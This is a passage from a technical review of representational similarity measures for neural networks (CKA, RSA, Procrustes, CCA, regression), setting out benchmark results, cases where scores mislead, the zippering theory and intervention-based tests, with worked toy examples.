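P = **11**ᵀ/n + αHKH

K is the Gram matrix, H is the centering matrix, and α is small enough that no entry of P is negative. CKA computed on P equals ordinary CKA. The new measures either compare layers after t steps of the walk or multiply the matrices of several layers to compare whole networks.

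Taking more steps makes the largest components dominate linear CKA even more. The rows and columns of HKH sum to zero, so P^t = **11**ᵀ/n + α^t(HKH)^t, which raises each component's variance to the power t. For networks A and B, the score falls from 0.22 at t = 1 to 0.02 at t = 2. A measure can therefore do better on some of these tests while becoming less sensitive to small components, the weakness that Ding and colleagues found in CKA.

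### Agreement with behaviour and separation of families

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, used a finer measure of function than accuracy. They took 19 vision models of different designs, and included untrained versions of some. For each of 20 image datasets, they trained a linear classifier on every model's activations, usually from the layer before the output. They then compared the classifiers' answers in several ways, such as whether two models made mistakes on the same images or confused the same classes. Finally, they correlated these behavioural similarities between models with the similarities given by each representational measure.

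Meanwhile, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, tested whether measures can recognise families of models. They used 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, which they sorted by architecture and by whether training used labels. To score a measure, they used d′, the gap between the average score within a family and the average score between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores:

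d′ = (μ_within − μ_between)/√(½(σ²_within + σ²_between))

| Measure | Agreement with behaviour (Bo and colleagues) | Separation of families, d′ (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 2.96 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | 3.91 |
| RSA | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 | 2.09 |
| CCA | 0.22 | 1.55 for PWCCA, 1.02 for SVCCA |

Both studies rated regression and CCA lowest. Bo and colleagues think regression is too flexible, because it can map a complex representation onto a simpler one and still predict well. They found that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones.

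Their result depends partly on the choice of models. An untrained network behaves very differently from a trained one, so any measure that separates the two will agree with behaviour to some extent. Procrustes separated them with a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for regression. The study does not show that Procrustes would agree as well with behaviour if only trained networks were compared, and Bo and colleagues say that finer distinctions, such as different random starts, still need testing. The classifiers were also linear, and since CKA amounts to a comparison of linear readouts, the test may favour it and its relatives over measures that match single units.

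The ranking of measures by how well they separate model families depends on the criterion. In an earlier, smaller version of the study, Wu and colleagues also computed the probability that a random pair from the same family scores higher than a random pair from different families. It was 0.926 for RSA, 0.899 for soft matching, 0.898 for Procrustes and 0.814 for regression. They conclude that stricter measures separate families better, which is consistent with the d′ values of 3.59 for soft matching and 3.03 for Procrustes, but the two are practically equal in the probabilities. Because d′ depends on the scale of the scores as well as their order, part of the gap may come from how each measure spreads its values.

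The same caution applies to the highest value in the 2026 study. The team combined all the measures with *similarity network fusion*, a method from genetics that treats each measure's scores as a network of links between models and strengthens links that several measures support. The fused score had a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of any single measure. The method also weakens links that few measures support, which makes clusters tighter and so raises d′. Simply averaging the measures did not help, so the fusion probably does more than pool the scores, but a threefold gain in d′ does not mean that the fused score contains three times as much information.

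In the fused scores, models trained without labels grouped together whether they were convolutional networks or transformers, which counts against the test's assumption that models of one family are alike. Wu and colleagues had already acknowledged in the earlier study that this assumption is a human intuition, and that models from different families may converge.

### Why the tests disagree

The tests reward different kinds of similarity, so the same property can help a measure on one test and hurt it on another. Layer matching favours measures that are insensitive to differences caused by random initialisation, while the test with misleading sentence pairs favours measures that are sensitive to them. PWCCA did best on the sentence-pair test but did badly at layer matching on convolutional networks. It gives weight to low-variance directions, which are often noise but sometimes carry information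 a classifier needs.

Tests based on architecture families and tests based on behaviour can also favour different measures. Bo and colleagues found that soft matching, which compares single units, was the best at telling architectures apart, with a d′ of 1.61, while none of their behavioural comparisons separated architectures with a d′ above 0.61. If architecture has little effect on what these models do, then a measure that is good at recognising it responds mainly to differences that do not affect behaviour. Such a measure is useful for learning how a model was built but less suited to learning what it can do.

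Almudévar and Ortega make this dependence explicit in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. To compare two layers, one first chooses which maps a reader of the representation may use, such as rotations only or all linear maps. The score is the share of variance that the best allowed map explains, computed in both directions, with the lower value kept. Adding maps to the allowed set can never lower the score. For networks A and B, the score is 0.20 with rotations, 0.36 with rotations and isotropic scaling, and 1 with all linear maps. Each score is correct for a reader limited to those maps.

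Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Among the fully connected networks, a score for how well one layer can reproduce another by rotation and scaling explained 94 per cent of the variation in CKA, 91 per cent in RSA and 65 per cent in SVCCA. CKA and RSA therefore behave much like that score. The evidence is only correlational, and the study did not include transformers.

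They also examined the choice of task using CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They checked how well one network's later layers worked when they received another network's activations through a trained connecting layer. Pairs of layers were almost always at least as interchangeable for the 20 groups as for the 100 classes, although the representations were the same in both cases. This could explain part of the disagreement between benchmarks, because a test on a coarse task misses differences that a finer one detects.

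### Choosing a measure

The first step is to decide which differences should count, because no benchmark can decide this. Regression and CCA are suitable for checking whether a linear map can extract the same information from two layers. The evidence favours CKA and Procrustes distance for comparing overall geometry and for agreement with behaviour. Neighbour measures suit questions about which inputs a network groups together, and soft matching suits questions about single units.

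For tracking how networks' outputs differ, *ReSi* recommends Jaccard similarity for vision, RSA for graphs, and *distance correlation* for language. Distance correlation is computed like CKA but with plain distances between inputs instead of squared ones, so the largest distances have less influence. It gives A and B a score of 0.44, twice CKA's score. These recommendations come from tests on classifiers, mostly on their last hidden layers, so they may not hold for other networks or layers.

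Researchers can also repeat the test on the networks they are studying. To test a claim that a training method changes a network's representations, they can train a few networks with each method and check whether the measure separates the groups. If the measure cannot separate networks that differ in a known and much larger way, such as being trained on correct or random labels, a high similarity score between the two methods is weak evidence that their representations are alike.

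In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, results from debiased CKA and RSA correlated at 0.91. But CKA gave higher scores than RSA did to a later visual region and lower scores to early visual areas, which the researchers attribute to CKA giving more weight to a few dominant directions. The overall pattern is therefore safer to report than the ranking of individual regions.

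Finally, a report should state all preprocessing steps in order. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026), which compares numerical representations of scientific articles, does this for debiased CKA and the Procrustes angle: it scales each article's vector to length 1 and then centres the columns. With this order, adding a constant to a unit can change the score. For example, adding 3 to network A's first unit for every input lowers the ordinary CKA between the changed network and the original from 1 to 0.49.

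## High scores between networks that work differently

The benchmarks check scores against the networks' training or outputs. Neither determines how a network works internally, so several groups have built networks that they knew worked differently and tested whether the scores reflected the difference.

### What a table of activations leaves out

A similarity score depends only on the activations for chosen inputs, so it can hide differences in how networks work. Two small networks for the two-switch problem illustrate this. Each input, x or y, is 1 if its switch is on and 0 if it is off, and the output should be 1 when exactly one switch is on. Write r for the rectified linear function. Network P has the units r(x + y) and r(x + y − 1) and subtracts twice the second from the first. Network Q has the units r(x − y) and r(y − x) and adds them.

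| Switches | P, unit 1 | P, unit 2 | Q, unit 1 | Q, unit 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only x on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only y on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P counts the switches that are on and corrects the count when both are on, while Q has a separate detector for each switch being on alone. Linear CKA between the two layers is 0.04, and the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, because the only pattern the layers share is the answer.

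A small change to Q gives a network that computes a different function but has a perfect score with Q on every measure. If Q's first unit becomes r(2x − y − 1), the activations for the four switch settings stay the same, so no measure that uses only these activations can distinguish the two networks. But if x is 0.5 and y is 0, Q outputs 0.5 and the new network outputs 0.

Most measures also ignore rotations, so they cannot detect that network A in the running example and its rotated copy distribute computation differently across their units.

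### Different cues with the same geometry

Two networks can also get a high similarity score because they use different cues that vary together across the tested inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a *mimic effect*. They simulated two systems, one that measures the similarity of inputs by distance and one that measures it by angle. Groups of inputs in different directions from the origin can be far apart in both systems, but groups in the same direction at different distances from it are far apart only in the system that uses distance. The correlation between the two systems' tables of similarities was high on one dataset and low on another from the same population, although neither system had changed.

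Their second study used trained image classifiers of a standard design, VGG-16. One network learned to classify ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Three others learned from images in which a single added pixel gave away the class through its position. The three versions differed in where the pixels went:

- In the first, classes that the ordinary network represented as similar had pixels close together.
- In the second, the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances between classes.
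- In the third, the relation was reversed, so similar classes had pixels far apart.

All three pixel networks classified images perfectly when the pixel was present and were near chance without it, so they relied on the pixel alone. The ordinary network was equally accurate with and without the pixel. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the ordinary network and the first pixel network was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The other two pixel networks scored much lower. On images without the pixel, all three scored low.

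The pixel carries no information about how images within a class differ, so the near-perfect score probably came from the distances between classes. RSA measured those distances correctly, but they don't show that the networks used the same features of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the test with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. A network that relied entirely on a small added patch matched the recordings as well as one trained on ImageNet and then on the original pictures, provided that the patch positions followed the geometry of the recordings.

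The researchers placed the cues to copy a known geometry, and such a match is unlikely to happen by accident. They argue that different networks could still produce similar geometries because real categories form hierarchies. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses texture and one that uses shape may well arrange the categories alike. In a fourth study, they placed the pixels according to such a hierarchy instead of a measured geometry, and they concluded that misleadingly high scores are plausible in practice.

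Researchers don't yet know how often natural cues mimic each other this closely, but the remedy is the same either way. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* recommends changing the images experimentally to separate the cues, as removing the pixel did here.

### Units that specialise

The cleanest test so far of whether scores reflect the organisation of units comes from *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. The researchers trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits and compared the activations of the 800 units before the output. Half of the networks trained in the usual way. The other half had an added loss that made units specialise by digit:

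1. Record each unit's activations over a batch of 256 images and scale them to length 1. Call the result z_i for unit i.
2. Find the unit's preferred digit, the one with the highest mean activation.
3. Reward similarity between units with the same preferred digit, and penalise it between units with different ones.

For unit i and another unit p with the same preferred digit, the penalty is

−log [exp(z_i·z_p/τ)/Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_i·z_j/τ)], with τ = 0.07

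which is small when unit i responds much more like p than like the other units. The researchers averaged it over all such pairs and added it to the usual loss with a weight of 10. They trained 20 networks of each type from different random starts.

To compare how the units were organised, the researchers treated each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to the images. In ordinary networks these points form a continuous cloud, and in the specialised ones they form clusters. The *Gromov–Wasserstein distance* compares two clouds using the matching of points that best preserves the distances within each cloud. The researchers rescaled it so that 1 means the clouds have the same shape and 0 means they differ as much as a cloud differs from a single point.

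| | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Procrustes R² with ordinary networks | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of unit organisation to ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on clear images | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 0.318 | 0.282 |
| Spread of each digit's attribution over units (entropy) | 5.92 | 5.76 |
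| Overlap of attribution between digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Clustering of similar weights by digit, second convolutional layer | 0.277 | 0.501 |

By all three standard measures, a specialised network was as similar to an ordinary one as two ordinary networks were to each other. The lower rows show how the networks worked differently. *Attribution* estimates how much each unit contributes to a digit's score by multiplying the unit's activation by the effect of a small change in that activation. The entropies correspond to roughly 370 equally important units per digit in the ordinary networks and 315 in the specialised ones, where different digits also shared fewer of those units. For the last row, the researchers linked channels with similar weights and measured how often linked channels preferred the same digit.

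This is strong evidence that a large change in the organisation of units can leave the scores unchanged. The researchers caused the change, they used many random starts, and accuracy on clear images stayed within 0.3 points. It is weaker evidence that the networks worked in importantly different ways. The added loss groups units by digit, so it almost directly trains for more digit-specific attribution and weights. It also made the units more selective, and the researchers did not separate that effect from the clustering itself.

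The difference in behaviour was modest too. Accuracy did not differ significantly at any single level of blur, only when averaged over the three strongest levels.

The measures also respond to specialisation to some extent. In a separate series of networks, raising the weight of the added loss from 10 to 50 lowered CKA with the unmodified network from 0.982 to 0.936, which is below the typical score between two ordinary networks. CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance are designed to ignore differences in which units respond to what. A measure that matches single units might have detected such a difference, but the researchers did not include one.

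A second experiment in the same paper tested how many units are needed for a high score. The researchers took two samples of about 100 cells from 1,139 recorded in the mouse retina, one spread evenly over the cloud of cells and the other in ten tight groups. CKA with the full set of cells was 0.97 for the spread sample and 0.98 for the grouped one. Results were similar for most of the 17 brain recordings and models they tested, though in a video network the scores were 0.93 and 0.89. So two layers can have a high CKA even when most of the units in one have no counterpart in the other.

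### Similar early layers with different filters

Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of trained, memorising and untrained networks. This happens because a layer with many random filters roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so an untrained first layer already has much of the geometry of the images. If training changes that geometry only a little, all three networks will have similar representations at this depth, whatever their later layers compute.

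Davari and colleagues averaged their scores over five random starts and compared the filters of the first two layers. The filters looked different, but this is weak evidence on its own, because mixing the filters of a layer by a rotation makes every one look different without changing the Gram matrix of the weighted sums they produce. The linear probes are better evidence of a difference. A researcher with only the CKA scores could have concluded that the memorising network had learned the same early features as the one that generalised.

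### Features that take up little variance

A score can also mislead when the features that distinguish two networks take up little of the variance in their representations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output several unrelated features of each input, so that every feature mattered equally to the task. In the simplest case, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs. It had to report the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard.

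The network learned both features perfectly, but the easy one dominated the last hidden layer. A plot of the first two principal components had two clusters, which matched the two values of the easy feature and did not show the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its outputs for the hard one were at chance until they kept at least four.

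Learning order explains part of the gap, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature through many different intermediate patterns. When the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted the variance of every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Rare features took up less variance than common ones, and transformers represented features they had to output early more strongly than those they output later.

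Lampinen and colleagues then used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features, with five networks for each pair. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums could look less alike than either did to a network that computed only easy features, although ideally networks trained on the same two features would look the most alike. Replacing Euclidean with cosine distance gave similar results.

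The researchers treat this as a failure of RSA to reflect what the networks compute. That is right if "compute" means the mapping from inputs to outputs. But there are many ways to work out whether a sum is odd, so two networks with the same hard task may have used different intermediate steps, as P and Q do. In that case, the low score partly reflects a real difference in mechanism. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the researchers knew what the networks had to output but not how they computed it.

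The bias can also raise a score when two networks share a dominant easy feature and differ only in their hard ones. Lampinen and colleagues warn in the 2025 follow-up that RSA and principal components highlight only some of the features a system uses.

### The same function with a low score

A low score is also weak evidence that two networks compute different functions. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in an image. At a late layer, colour accounted for the most variance in networks without residual connections, while shape accounted for the most in residual networks. A variance-weighted measure would therefore rate the two designs as different, although they answer the same questions. The pattern depended on the task and changed when the images contained three objects.

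For linear networks with one hidden layer, Braun and colleagues derived exact formulas for all the weights that solve a task perfectly. They then moved networks step by step through this set of solutions. The outputs on the training data stayed fixed while the hidden activations drifted, and a linear decoder they had fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed.

They compared networks during these walks and found that the type of solution mattered more than the function:

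- Networks with unconstrained solutions had RSA scores that fluctuated unpredictably, whether the two networks computed the same function or not.
- Networks with the smallest possible weights had constant scores with one another. So did networks with the smallest hidden activations and output weights.
- A network from one of these two constrained groups never matched one from the other perfectly, even when both computed the same function.

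Linear regression gave high scores between networks that computed different functions, especially when the predicting network had an unconstrained solution. In linear networks, this happens because every hidden unit is a weighted sum of the inputs. A layer that retains all the input directions, including those irrelevant to its task, can therefore predict the hidden layer of any other linear network.

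The theory also explains why noise in the weights removes the freedom. Random errors in the output weights multiply the hidden activations, so they do more damage when the activations are large. Errors in the input weights pass through the output weights, so they do more damage when those are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected extra loss is proportional to

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where H contains the hidden activations and W₂ the output weights. In the running example, suppose that a network has to output f and g separately. If it represents a feature with strength a, it needs an output weight of 1/a, and that feature adds 4a² + 1/a² to the sum. Networks A and B, with strengths 3 and 1 in opposite order, both have a total of 41.1. The total is lowest, at 8, when both strengths are 0.71. Noise therefore favours a single Gram matrix, in which f and g are equally strong, and the difference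 between A and B disappears.

Braun and colleagues tested the idea in nonlinear networks trained on handwritten digits from eight random initializations. They enlarged the trained networks in ways that leave the outputs unchanged, such as adding units whose outputs are not used or duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights. Without noise, test accuracy was unaffected. With noise in the weights, performance fell faster in the enlarged networks than in the originals, though duplicating units did less harm because the duplicates' errors partly average out.

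### The case that hard tasks force alignment

Yamins and Nayebi make the strongest case for the opposite view. They argue that a hard task leaves so few efficient solutions that two networks which solve it must be alike inside. Their theorem about adjacent layers, which matches units one to one, requires the two networks to agree up to a linear map in both layers. A further theorem starts from the last layer alone and works backwards:

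1. Suppose that the two networks agree, up to a linear map, at the last layer.
2. Each network produces that layer as a weighted sum of nonlinear units in the layer before, so two such sums must be equal: b + Σ_j v_j φ(g_j) = b̃ + Σ_i ṽ_i φ(g̃_i). Here φ is the nonlinearity, the g's are the inputs to the units, the v's are weights, b is a constant, and the tilde marks the second network.
3. If neither sum contains redundant units, the two can almost never be equal unless the units themselves match, up to order and rescaling.
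4. The earlier layers therefore match too, and the argument repeats one layer further back.

They call this *zippering* and connect it to similarity scores. If the CKA between two layers is very close to 1, a linear map nearly relates them. Near-perfect scores in two adjacent layers would then be evidence that the networks share their units, if the task needs all of them.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The networks must be *minimal*, with no redundant units in any layer. The theorem also excludes a small set of exceptional weights and assumes that training does not lead networks to them. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would, but they leave the question open.

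The argument also requires the two networks to agree over a range of inputs, not just at separate points, because it relies on the kinks of the units. P and Q agree at all four switch settings, but at x = y = 0.5, P outputs 1 and Q outputs 0. Researchers usually know only the networks' test accuracy, which cannot rule out such a difference.

Real networks agree only approximately, so there is a version with errors. The share of units in a layer that match with accuracy θ is at least

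1 − e² ∏ L_ℓ²/((1 − θ)² d)

where e is the error at the last layer and d the number of units. Each L_ℓ is the largest factor by which the error can grow from one layer to the one before it. Take 500 units, θ = 0.9, e = 0.1 and a factor of 2 per layer. The bound then guarantees that 99 per cent of the units match one layer back, 49 per cent four layers back, and none five layers back. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet estimated these factors for standard designs, so it is unclear how deep the guarantee reaches in practice.

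The central question is whether trained networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that a network with many parameters need not have idle units, and that language models would not keep improving with size if the added units were useless. However, Raghu and colleagues preserved nearly all of a layer's accuracy with 25 directions out of 512. The specialised digit networks, with 800 units to recognise ten digits, were probably far from minimal too. This allowed two very different arrangements of units to have the same accuracy and the same CKA.

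Some experimental results favour the theory. Yamins and Nayebi cite a comparison of image classifiers trained from different random starts, in which a linear map related the layers closely before each nonlinearity and less closely after it. The networks repeatedly diverge and come back together, as the theory would predict. They also cite a study of recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more alike, even though the weights became more different.

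The theory predicts that regression should track behaviour better than CKA among networks that perform well, because redundant copies of units affect CKA and RSA but not regression. Bo and colleagues found the reverse, but their set of models included untrained ones, which the theory does not cover. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with only high-performing networks.

In transformers, the predicted match between units holds inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each block, but not in the residual stream. Comparing residual-stream coordinates one to one could therefore miss units that two transformers share.

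### What interventions on activations add

A similarity score describes activations but doesn't test whether the network uses the information in them. Researchers can test this with an *intervention*, in which they change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Lampinen and colleagues intervened on one of their networks that computed an easy and a hard feature. For each feature, they took the difference between the average activations when it was present and when it was absent, then shifted the activations for every test input by adding or subtracting a multiple of that difference.

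Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input and left all its answers about the hard feature unchanged. Moving them along the hard feature's direction flipped only the hard answers, except that extremely large changes also affected the easy ones. Flipping the hard answers took a much smaller change, because the activations for the hard feature's two values lie closer together. The hard feature's direction has low variance, so a variance-weighted score nearly ignores it, yet it controlled half of the network's output. The test covered a single small network, and the researchers knew in advance which features to look for.

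*Model stitching* extends the idea to two networks by feeding one network's activations into the other's later layers through a trained connecting layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* shows that success in one direction is not enough to establish similarity. A layer can always be stitched to the next layer of the same network, because the network's own weights do the conversion, but the reverse usually fails if information has been lost between the two layers. The paper therefore stitches in both directions, divides the accuracy of each stitched network by that of the intact one, and keeps the lower ratio.

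Perfect stitching does not establish a shared mechanism. Linear maps can stitch P and Q perfectly in both directions. For example, if Q's first unit receives P's first unit minus twice P's second, and Q's other unit receives 0, Q outputs the right answer for every setting. Stitching tests whether one network's later layers *can* use what the other has computed, and it succeeds here because both layers contain the answer.

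Deleting single units does show that P and Q work differently, since two networks with the same mechanism should fail in matching ways when a researcher damages matching parts. Without its second unit, P is wrong only when both switches are on, where it outputs 2, whereas Q without either of its units is wrong only when one particular switch is on alone.

Morcos and colleagues deleted units and Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers, and in both studies the results supported the similarity scores. Such experiments take more work than computing a score, and in large networks the hard part is deciding which units or directions to change.
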